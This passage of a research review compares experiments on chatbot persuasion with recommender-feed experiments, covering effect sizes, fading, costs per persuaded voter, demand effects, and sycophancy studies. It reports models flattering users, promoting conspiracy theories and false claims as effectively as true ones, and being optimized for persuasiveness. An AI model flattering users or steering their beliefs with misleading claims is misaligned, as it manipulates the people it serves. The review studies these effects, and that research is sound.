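The dialogue figures measure movement towards whichever side the model argued for, while the X figure measures a net shift in one political direction. In the US election experiment, one model moved people towards Harris and another moved people towards Trump. If the two models were equally persuasive, the average preference across all participants would have barely changed, even though both models persuaded people.

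Suppose everyone in a population talks to a chatbot about one policy, with 60% of the chatbots arguing for it and 40% against. If each conversation moves opinion by 8.8 scale points, the net shift is

(0.6 − 0.4) × 8.8 ≈ 1.8 scale points

or about 0.06 SD. After a month, with 36% remaining, the net shift would be about 0.02 SD. With an even split it would be zero. X's algorithm needs no such adjustment because the 0.12 SD is already an average over everyone who switched it on, including Democrats, who hardly moved. As a guide to the effect on public opinion as a whole, the table therefore favours dialogue unless one side has most of the chatbots.

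People's opinions can change even when the average does not. If each person talks to a chatbot from their own side, the two sides could move apart while the average stays the same. A recommender that pushes each side further in its own direction would have the same result. The Meta experiments could have detected some of this because they measured the gap between people's feelings about the two parties, but it would not show up in an average shift in policy opinion.

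### One conversation and many

Feed experiments repeat the treatment every time someone opens the app. Most dialogue experiments test one conversation, so the table may understate what a model could achieve over months. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose someone has one conversation a month about the same policy, each adds 8.80 scale points, and 36% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The effect straight after a conversation would eventually level off at

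8.80 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 13.8 scale points

and fall to about 5 points just before the next one. With an SD of 30, that is a cycle between 0.46 and 0.17 SD, so even its low point would be above the X result.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The ten-month follow-up suggests that fading slows after a while, so more of the effect would build up. But a model that has already used its best arguments probably cannot add another 8.80 points each time, which would reduce the total. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the real-world consequences of AI's advantage over human persuaders may depend on how often people talk to AI, since that advantage was much smaller months after one conversation.

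The limited evidence on repetition is mixed. The second conversation in the British study worked about as well as the first (8.99 and 8.80 points), so the first did not make people resistant to the next. However, the second drew on a much wider set of issues, so people usually did not hear the same case twice. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank with each question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers.

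*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to repeated exposure. Italian adults discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with one of four assigned models once a week for four weeks. Each session had ten turns on the same topic. The final dataset contains 3,080 conversations with 770 people.

The study's design limits what these conversations can show about persuasion. Carrillo and colleagues told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments and keep them on the subject, rather than argue for an assigned position. After each session, they asked people how much the conversation had changed their views, so the results depend on people noticing any change and reporting it accurately. The study also had no comparison group that went without the conversations. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four weeks, and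 they may have been the ones who most enjoyed talking to a model.

A longer trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days, or at least 140 minutes in total. That is about 15 times the length of one British conversation. Some people discussed personal matters, some discussed other set topics, and some chose their own. Participants were asked whether they would turn to an AI or a human in various situations. The trial shows that this much conversation is feasible in a randomized trial, but ChatGPT was not arguing for a political position, so the results cannot show whether the effects of a month of daily persuasion would add up or wear off.

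## Do chatbots change opinions in ordinary use?

In most of the dialogue experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a model and instructed the model to change their minds. In daily life, people can ignore a campaign's chatbot, and the assistants they use to fix a spreadsheet or ask about a rash usually have no instructions to argue for anything.

### The price of getting someone to talk

A voter has to receive a message before accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise earlier research for measuring only the second step. Their approach amounts to a multiplication:

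effect on the population = share who have the conversation × effect on those who have it

Two experiments estimated the effect of a conversation. In the first, 5,198 Americans watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, or heard the same case from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a text conversation. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. In the second, 5,267 people talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet about one of three issues, watched a real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement on one of those issues, or were in a control group. The advertisements were slightly more persuasive than the chatbot, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.018).

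Lin and colleagues' comparison with advertising was more favourable to chatbots. Chen and colleagues' instructions may explain part of the difference. They told the model to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability. This is close to deep canvassing, which did worse than a plain instruction in the British experiments. Their chatbot also wrote only about 280 words in a typical conversation, roughly the length of a single message from the AI that beat the elite debaters.

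The researchers recruited people in three ways to estimate the cost of a conversation. They assumed that every 100 conversations would produce five lasting supporters, as in the first experiment.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
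| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, no chatbot | $0.05 | $100 |

In the second row, 102 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least one message to the chatbot, and 73 wrote at least two. At those rates, an advertisement seen by a million people would produce about 12,400 conversations, and 8,800 of those would continue past the first message. If 5% of those 8,800 people changed their minds, the campaign would gain about 440 supporters, or 0.044% of everyone who saw the advertisement. Counting only people who wrote a second message raises the cost per person persuaded from $53 to about $74.

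The $100 figure for ordinary advertising is much less solid than it looks. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, where people can look away. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, and made no such reduction for the chatbot. With the median answer, the effect is 0.7 points and the cost is

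$0.05 / 0.007 ≈ $7 per person persuaded

Advertising would then cost roughly a seventh to a tenth as much as the chatbot. Even a chatbot with three times the lasting effect would cost $16 to $25 per person. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions and observed that people who came through Meta were less engaged than the survey panel. Their claim that chatbots may already be cheaper therefore depends on an unusually pessimistic view of advertising.

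Finding an audience is difficult whether or not that assumption holds. The survey panel had about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 supporters.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Demand effects may inflate the measured effect of a conversation, and they are a bigger concern for dialogue than for feeds. Most people in the trial of hostile posts on X noticed no change in their experience, but someone who has heard nine minutes of argument for a policy will almost certainly realize that the conversation was meant to persuade them.

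Having a control group talk to the same model about firefighters or travel partly solves the problem, because it removes any effect of using a chatbot or answering the same question twice. The demand effect remains, because only the treatment group sees a political argument from which to guess the answer the researchers want.

Some researchers hide their purpose from participants. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) studied whether debating an AI can reduce hostility between political groups, but the researchers told participants that they were contributing opinions for AI training. The researchers assigned them a side to argue in a "role-playing game" and explained the real aim only afterwards.

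Delayed surveys are less likely to be distorted by politeness, because someone answering a month later has less reason to please the researchers and may not remember the conversation well. The 36% of GPT-4o's effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found after a month is therefore more likely to be real persuasion than the rest, although some people may repeat an earlier answer to be consistent. The part that disappeared may have been real persuasion, politeness, or both. The same reasoning supports the two-month result on conspiracy theories and the small shift that remained ten months after the contest with human experts.

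The petition and donation results measure behaviour, so they are hard to dismiss as polite survey answers. However, no dialogue experiment has measured how people voted.

Demand effects are also unlikely to distort comparisons between two persuaders much. People who talked to a fast AI and people who talked to a slowed one could guess the study's purpose equally well, so demand effects should mostly cancel out when the two groups are compared. The same reasoning applies to the AI's lead over canvassers and to the gain from telling a model to supply facts. The immediate shifts in candidate preference in Canada are the most vulnerable to demand effects, because they were not confirmed by a delayed survey or a behavioural measure.

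### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and some of them ask about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey from around the 2024 UK election. In the past four weeks, 9% of respondents had got political information from a chatbot, 36% from social media and 54% from television. Among chatbot users, 32% had used them to research politics or current affairs before the election.

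These ordinary assistants are the closer parallel to a recommender, because any effect on political opinion is usually a by-product of some other goal.

Ordinary assistants' replies contain a lot of material that can persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using questions from four Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. They instructed the models to be persuasive in some of the conversations, then used another model to look for 40 persuasive techniques in the replies. Without the instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common technique was a logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments.

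The figure of nearly 100% rests on a very broad definition of persuasion. An accurate explanation of why inflation rises could count as a logical appeal, and so could most good answers to a question. The researchers did not measure anyone's opinions, and they say that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades. Their comparison with models told to persuade is more informative. Those models framed information to favour one view more often (a rise of 18.4 percentage points) and invited the user to reflect less often (a fall of 17.6 points). Experiments with models told to persuade may therefore be a poor guide to what people hear from an ordinary assistant.

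Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested ordinary and instructed models in the same experiment. They first gave 43 models the same policy questions as a large survey of American voters, to see which leaned left or right on each topic. Then 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned the person to one of these:

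- a three-minute chat with a left- or right-leaning model that had no instruction except to stay on topic
- the same kind of chat with an instruction to argue for one side
- a chat with a model told to present both sides
- no chat.

People who talked to the uninstructed models did not move towards the models' positions. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17). The top of that interval is a shift of one to two points, judging by how the study's other odds ratios convert into percentage points. Instructing the models to argue for one side added 10.6 points. Some of that gain could be a demand effect, since people recorded their opinions straight after the chat and a one-sided model makes the desired answer easier to guess.

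One reason for the null result may be that a model's leanings show up only faintly in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues also put users' opening questions from real political conversations with ChatGPT to five other models and had a panel of models judge the replies. The judges rated between 64% and 80% of those models' replies neutral, although they often disagreed. A model that picks the liberal answer when a survey forces it to choose may list the arguments when someone asks about gun control.

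Models can change people's minds without being instructed to. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, about either a set of policy proposals or travel. The researchers encouraged people to treat the model as a discussion partner. After about ten minutes, 44% of those who had discussed policy said their views had changed. The policy group's ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for general political questions and 1.30 points for questions about AI policy.

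Those averages count movement in any direction, so they don't measure net shift, even though they appear to be 9 and 13 scale points, as large as the effects of deliberate persuasion. If one person moves up a point and another moves down a point, the average movement is one point and the net shift is zero. Careless ratings also count as movement. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those from models instructed to persuade.

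The six models had very similar effects. The changes also resembled those in deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses policy in small groups. This helps to reconcile the two experiments, because if all models mostly supply the same relevant facts, people may change their minds on particular proposals without some models moving them to the left and others to the right. Hewitt's conversations were also three times as long as Aldahoul's, and a 0–10 rating can register a small change that a choice between "support" and "oppose" would miss.

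An assistant can also have a slant that its user doesn't notice. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read short summaries of two historical events, one of them the Seattle general strike of 1919. Summaries that a chatbot wrote in answer to neutral questions influenced opinions even though they were accurate. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of models and the Swedish election, cites earlier research in which biased suggestions from writing assistants shifted users' attitudes, sometimes without their realising it.

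In another experiment, a few exchanges with a deliberately biased chatbot shifted political opinions, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. Jillian Fisher's team measured only the immediate effect, so how long the shift lasted is unknown.

The multiplication at the start of this section shows why a deliberate slant would matter more in a popular assistant than in a campaign's chatbot. Suppose 9% of adults discuss a policy with assistants whose makers have told them to argue for one side, and each conversation has the 10.6-point effect from Aldahoul's experiment. Support across the whole population rises by

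0.09 × 10.6 ≈ 0.95 percentage points

at first, and by about a third of a point after a month if 36% of the effect remains. This is a generous calculation, because the 9% in the British survey had asked about politics in general, through various companies' products. Even so, the later figure is several times the 0.044 points from the Meta advertisement. With no instruction to take sides, the best estimate from the same experiment is about zero.

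### Models that agree with the user

Models also tend to flatter people and take their side, which researchers call sycophancy. This could make people surer of what they already think, whatever their politics. A recommender that mostly shows people posts they agree with raises the same worry.

In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues tested whether chatbots change opinions (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). In the first, 1,083 participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short chat with GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Depending on the group, the model validated their view, challenged it, discussed it without special instructions, or talked about cats and dogs as a control.

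Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Iyer calls these percentage points, but they appear to be points on a rating scale. The model without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

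The third experiment tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Validation made people enjoy the conversation more, but their attitudes became more extreme mainly when the model gave facts on only one side. Facts were also important in the studies of conspiracy theories and election campaigns. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, so they may not notice when an assistant leaves out the other side's facts.

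Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that chatting with an ordinary, measurably sycophantic model reduced polarization, which they measured as the gap between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then had either no chat or a chat with an ordinary model or one told to be more sycophantic.

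The ordinary model offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap between people's views by 0.22 SD. If it gives someone five arguments for their choice and three against, the person may already have thought of most of the five, so the three are the new information. Conlon and Schwardmann favour an explanation of this kind. Consistent with this, the model improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on questions with a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the narrowing, but even then it did not push people significantly further apart than no chat did (p = 0.34).

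Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% wrongly expected the ordinary model to widen the gap. But the finding covers many kinds of decision, only some of them political. In Hewitt's political discussions, the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed (a rise of 0.03 points on the 0–10 scale, p = 0.71).

Studies in this area seem to disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that after discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic model, people felt more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that those experiments compared one kind of AI with another, so they can't show whether people would have done better without any AI. Rathje's first experiment and Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment both included a group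 that got no AI help on the subject, and an ordinary model didn't make people more extreme in either one.

Companies might still make their models more sycophantic if customers wanted it, much as recommenders give people more of what they click on. Rathje's participants preferred a model that agreed with them to one that challenged them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-sycophantic model as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like agreement only up to about the level that current models provide. The ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 others, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

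### Nobody has measured months of use

No published field experiment or panel study appears to have measured how months of ordinary chatbot use affect people's political opinions. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month study, also says that nobody has adequately tested whether real-world use moderates people's views or reflects them back.

The closest studies don't directly test whether chatbots change political opinions in ordinary use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks in a randomized trial with more than 300,000 messages, but they studied well-being, not politics. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, in which GPT-4 tried to make people either more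 sure or less sure of their views. It succeeded only in making them less sure, but the experiment tested deliberate influence rather than ordinary use.

Records of real conversations cover longer periods. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that they are more realistic than laboratory studies but are not designed to show cause and effect. Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, reports that language models can deepen ideological divisions in online discussion while making it more civil, but a post written with a model's help may not show what its author believes.

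A proper trial would have to be large. If months of ordinary use had an effect of 0.03 SD, about the size of the effects in the longer feed trials, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting it would need about

2 × (2.8 / 0.03)² ≈ 17,400 people per group

where 2.8 is the standard multiplier for that chance and a 5% significance level. Surveying people beforehand would help. If their opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.8, about 6,300 per group would be enough. Meta's Facebook experiments were larger than that. An AI company could run a similar trial by giving a random half of its consenting users a less agreeable assistant for six months and asking both halves about politics at the start, at the end and some time after the trial.

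## Is dialogue a new kind of influence or a stronger dose of a familiar one?

Newspapers, canvassers and television advertisements changed political opinions long before chatbots existed. Talking to a language model would be a qualitative break from that older persuasion if it did at least one of these things:

- moved people further than human persuaders or written arguments can
- had effects that faded more slowly
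- worked through a different mechanism
- became steadily more effective as developers trained models to persuade
- changed what people want, and not only what they believe.

### Size and staying power

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) gives a baseline from randomized experiments with one-way political messages. An opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically moves opinion by about five percentage points, or 0.1 standard deviations. One conversation with GPT-4o moved British policy opinions about three times as much, measured in standard deviations.

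Some ordinary messages do much better than the typical one. Coppock and two colleagues had people read a 1,000-word *Wall Street Journal* article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. On a seven-point scale, support rose by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats in an online sample, and by 0.52 and 0.29 among policy professionals. The ends of that scale are six points apart, so these increases equal about 19, 9, 9 and 5 points on a 0–100 scale. The estimates are imprecise, and the smallest could easily be zero, but they suggest that a newspaper column can sometimes match the 8.8 points from GPT-4o.

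The best evidence that AI exceeds the human range of persuasion comes from the contest with debaters and canvassers. In its first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average, while the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9. Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that a new persuader drawn from any of the human groups in those experiments would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI's average. They caution that experienced politicians or negotiators might do better than the people they recruited, and that everyone in the contest was talking to a stranger. This matters because a text from a friend or a doctor can be unusually persuasive.

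The effects of dialogue on political opinions don't seem to last unusually long. Coppock reports that between a third and a half of the effect of a one-way message remains after ten days. In the one study that also measured the effect after 30 days, it had not shrunk further. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, which is in the same range, and the effect of GPT-4o's written message lasted at least as well. The conspiracy experiment with no detectable fading after two months is an exception, but the effects of the conversations about antisemitic theories did fade. How long an effect lasts may therefore depend more on the subject than on the format.

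### Does a model persuade in a different way?

One argument that dialogue is a new kind of influence is that a model, unlike a newspaper column or a recommender, can answer the particular reasons a person gives. But a canvasser can do this too, and Hackenburg and colleagues regard the advantage of conversation over a written message as support for old theories of human communication. That advantage was also fairly small, and giving the model extra information about the person added even less.

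A model can also produce information much faster than a person can type. This speed gave the AI its lead over the debaters, since the lead disappeared when the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. The conversations did not get shorter under these limits and still lasted more than six turns. The limits mainly lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. Ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7 points.

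The number of claims predicted persuasion about equally well for humans and for AI. It explained 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of persuaders. Once the researchers accounted for it, humans were only 0.9 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, with an interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more. This suggests that AI persuades much as people do, but with more claims. The evidence is correlational because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, so persuaders who made more claims may also have chosen better ones.

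Coppock's account of human persuasion fits these results. He argues that people move a little towards the information they receive, even when they dislike it, and that a policy's supporters and opponents move by similar amounts. He distinguishes this from party cues, such as learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill, which can push the two sides in opposite directions. People who disagreed with a chatbot's position also moved towards it, and they moved further than average. Coppock would expect similar shifts, but opponents have more room to move on a 0–100 scale.

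Hackenburg and colleagues say that more information may persuade people because each claim adds a little persuasion, or because a longer list is more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener. A less reassuring explanation is that people may treat a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the facts themselves. If AI persuaded people mainly by leaving them no time to think of objections, earlier research suggests that its effects should fade faster than a human's. But months later, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had, although the human figure is too uncertain to settle the question.

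A familiar kind of influence can still have new consequences when it becomes faster. No campaign could ever have hired enough skilled debaters to talk with every voter. Hackenburg and colleagues say that campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, and they describe two ways this could concentrate power. The side with the better model could win arguments it would otherwise lose. If both sides have equally good models, the companies that supply them could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents.

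### Can training make models steadily more persuasive?

Developers can train a model directly on attitude change, which no newspaper or canvassing firm could do in the same way. In the British experiments, choosing replies with a reward model made open models clearly more persuasive. For companies' own models, it had no detectable effect in one experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the next.

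Hackenburg and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on what the method could do. But one successful round of optimization does not show that later rounds would also succeed. To show steady gains, researchers would have to train a model on the results of its own conversations, test it on new people, and repeat this several times. None of the British experiments did this.

Larger models alone would be a slow route to greater persuasion. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, another ten points would require

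10^(10 / 1.59) ≈ 2 million times as much computation.

Post-training looks more promising, because an update to GPT-4o added 3.5 points without a known change in model size. Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasiveness to keep rising in the near future. They also mention theories that people can be persuaded only to a certain extent, which would limit further gains.

Persuasion is also harder to optimize than engagement. A recommender gets new training data from every click, but a change of opinion leaves no such record, so the researchers had to question people before and after each conversation. Donations and sales, like clicks, are recorded automatically, so steady gains in persuasion may come sooner in fundraising and commerce than in politics.

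### Defences against being misled

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, doubt that AI will overturn elections. They draw on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are not gullible. In his view, people compare messages with what they already know, give more weight to sources that have proved competent, and mostly ignore appeals that go against their interests or values. But they change their minds when they meet a good argument. Most people, for example, accept the correct answer to a logic problem once someone shows them why it is correct.

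Simon and Altay also cite field evidence that political persuasion is weak. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in US general elections. A separate trial showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with models can change opinions. They argue that models do so by supplying facts and relevant counterarguments, and so may be most persuasive when the evidence supports their position.

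Later experiments have weakened that last claim. GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, unless it was required to be accurate. In the contest with experts, false claims worked about as well as true ones. Simon and Altay cite a large meta-analysis in which people were good at spotting false news, but judging a headline may be easier than judging one of many statistics in a long conversation.

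The defences Mercier describes may work better over time than within a single conversation. In the quiz experiment, people who had confidently resisted one of Claude's false arguments were less likely to follow its later advice. People can also avoid a chatbot they distrust, and Simon and Altay cite a survey in which only 27% trusted generative AI for political news. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. People might also come to trust a model on politics, without good reason, because it is usually right about cooking and spreadsheets.

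Simon and Altay's broader claim, that alarm about AI and elections exceeds the evidence, is easier to defend. The predicted disasters did not happen in 2024. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree but warn against mistaking this for stability, and Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy* warned in 2024 against a false sense of security. Much of the alarm concerned fake videos and mass-produced misinformation. The 2024 elections did not test what happens when many voters have long conversations with a model meant to persuade them.

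### Measuring a change in what people want

A person who wants cheap electricity may start supporting wind farms after reading in a model's reply that wind power is cheap. Their opinion of wind farms has changed, but they still want cheap electricity. If dialogue persuades mainly through facts, much of its measured effect could be changes in opinion like this one.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to measure changes in preferences caused by a recommender. Researchers can see what someone chooses but not what that person wants, so the method needs an assumption about how the two are connected. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, *u*, and an item's features as another list, *x*. The value of the item to the user is

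value = *u* · *x*

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Users are more likely to choose items of higher value. Given a record of what users saw and chose, a model can estimate their preferences at each point and predict how a new recommender would change them.

Suppose someone starts with a preference of 0.8 for gardening and 0.3 for politics, and after months on a feed has 0.2 for gardening and 0.9 for politics. A purely political video is now worth 0.9 to them, but would have been worth 0.3 under their old preferences. A platform that measures engagement would count this change as a success, while Carroll and colleagues would treat the gap of 0.6 as a possible warning sign.

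It is only a possible sign because tastes also change without a recommender. The researchers therefore also make a comparison with the preferences the user would have developed if shown random items. They call the change under random items the "natural" shift, though ideally they would compare with someone who could see all available content and fully control how their own tastes developed.

They tested the method on simulated users who could develop different preferences, some easier to satisfy than others. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards the easier ones. It scored 7.49 for engagement, but its choices scored −0.08 when judged by the users' original preferences. Adding a penalty for shifting users' preferences raised the second score to 6.21 and lowered engagement to 5.28. This is a loss of about 30% in engagement, which the researchers describe as slight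 but a company might not accept.

The simulation shows that training for engagement can create an incentive to change what people want. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed the simulated users to make it possible. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice. The "preferences" in the simulation are closer to momentary desires than to what a person would want on reflection.

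A dialogue experiment has the advantage that a control group can show how preferences would have developed without the conversation. But researchers would need more than a survey of opinions before and after. In the wind farm example, they could ask people to choose between cheaper electricity and an unspoilt landscape, then give both groups the same facts about costs and ask again. If the groups still chose differently, the conversation had probably changed how much participants valued each option. Researchers would also need to repeat the test weeks later and ask whether people endorsed the change after learning the conversation's purpose.

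No dialogue study in politics appears to have done all this, but several have done part of it:

- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* used chatbots to make people's moral judgments either stricter or more lenient, and measured them three times. Its authors claim to have changed core values, but the study was small, and judging an act to be wrong is different from wanting something.
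- *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking to a model temporarily made people give higher priority to values focused on themselves. The model had no instruction to promote any value, and was told to leave the final recommendation to the participant. This is close to a change in wants, but it was short-lived.
- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in future. Here the want itself changed. These first experiments measured it straight after the conversation, so the researchers followed them with the month-long trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, to see how preferences change over a longer period.

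The product experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* also measured choices and put a cash value on them. But someone who pays more for a book after talking to a chatbot may have learned something about it without any change in taste.

The best evidence so far that dialogue changes what people want concerns their desire to talk to an AI, not anything political. The conversations in that research were not meant to persuade anyone, so the change was a side effect of using the product, which is also a concern with recommenders.

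### What the recommender experiments predict about chatbots

Feed experiments mostly found small effects on political attitudes. What this implies for chatbots depends on why the effects were small.

One possible reason is that people are hard to persuade. If so, a chatbot should have little effect, whatever its instructions. The dialogue experiments are strong evidence against this for policy opinions, which shifted by several points after a few minutes of conversation. The explanation is better supported for feelings about the parties and opinions of famous candidates. Conversations about American elections barely changed either, and most feed experiments found little or no change in feelings about the parties.

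Another possible reason recommenders had small effects is that nobody designed them to change attitudes. If so, we can learn almost nothing from the feed experiments about a model built to persuade, and a system's effect should depend mostly on the goal someone gives it. Aldahoul's experiment supports this prediction, because models shifted opinions when told to argue for one side and had no detectable effect without that instruction.

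But the goal can't be the whole explanation. X's algorithm shifted opinions by 0.12 SD, though Gauthier and colleagues did not need to assume it was designed to. The trials that reordered feeds to reduce hostility between the parties had only small effects. A fairer test would be a feed ranked to win support for one policy, since dialogue moves policy opinions most. No published trial seems to have tested this.

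A third inference starts from how companies train the two technologies. Recommenders learn from clicks and viewing time, and assistants learn partly from people's ratings of their replies, so both learn to produce what users respond to well. If the training signal matters most, researchers can learn a good deal from the feed experiments about an ordinary assistant built only to please its users, but little about a campaign's chatbot. The ordinary assistant should have small, unplanned effects on political opinions and larger effects on users' habits and tastes.

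The limited evidence fits this prediction. Ordinary assistants have not pushed people towards a political side in experiments, but using one for emotional support made people more likely to choose AI again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which included a three-week trial, reports a related change in how people experience human company.

Carroll and colleagues' simulation suggests that these side effects could grow if companies changed what they train assistants to do. A simulated recommender that planned for engagement over a longer period shifted users' preferences much more than one that maximized immediate engagement. An assistant trained on ratings of single replies is more like the recommender that maximized immediate engagement, but training it to keep subscribers for months would make it more like the one that planned ahead.

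The comparison is limited, however, because a recommender can only promote posts that someone has already written, whereas an assistant can write whatever a particular user is likely to approve of. Small effects from feeds are therefore evidence, but not proof, that approval-seeking assistants also have small effects.
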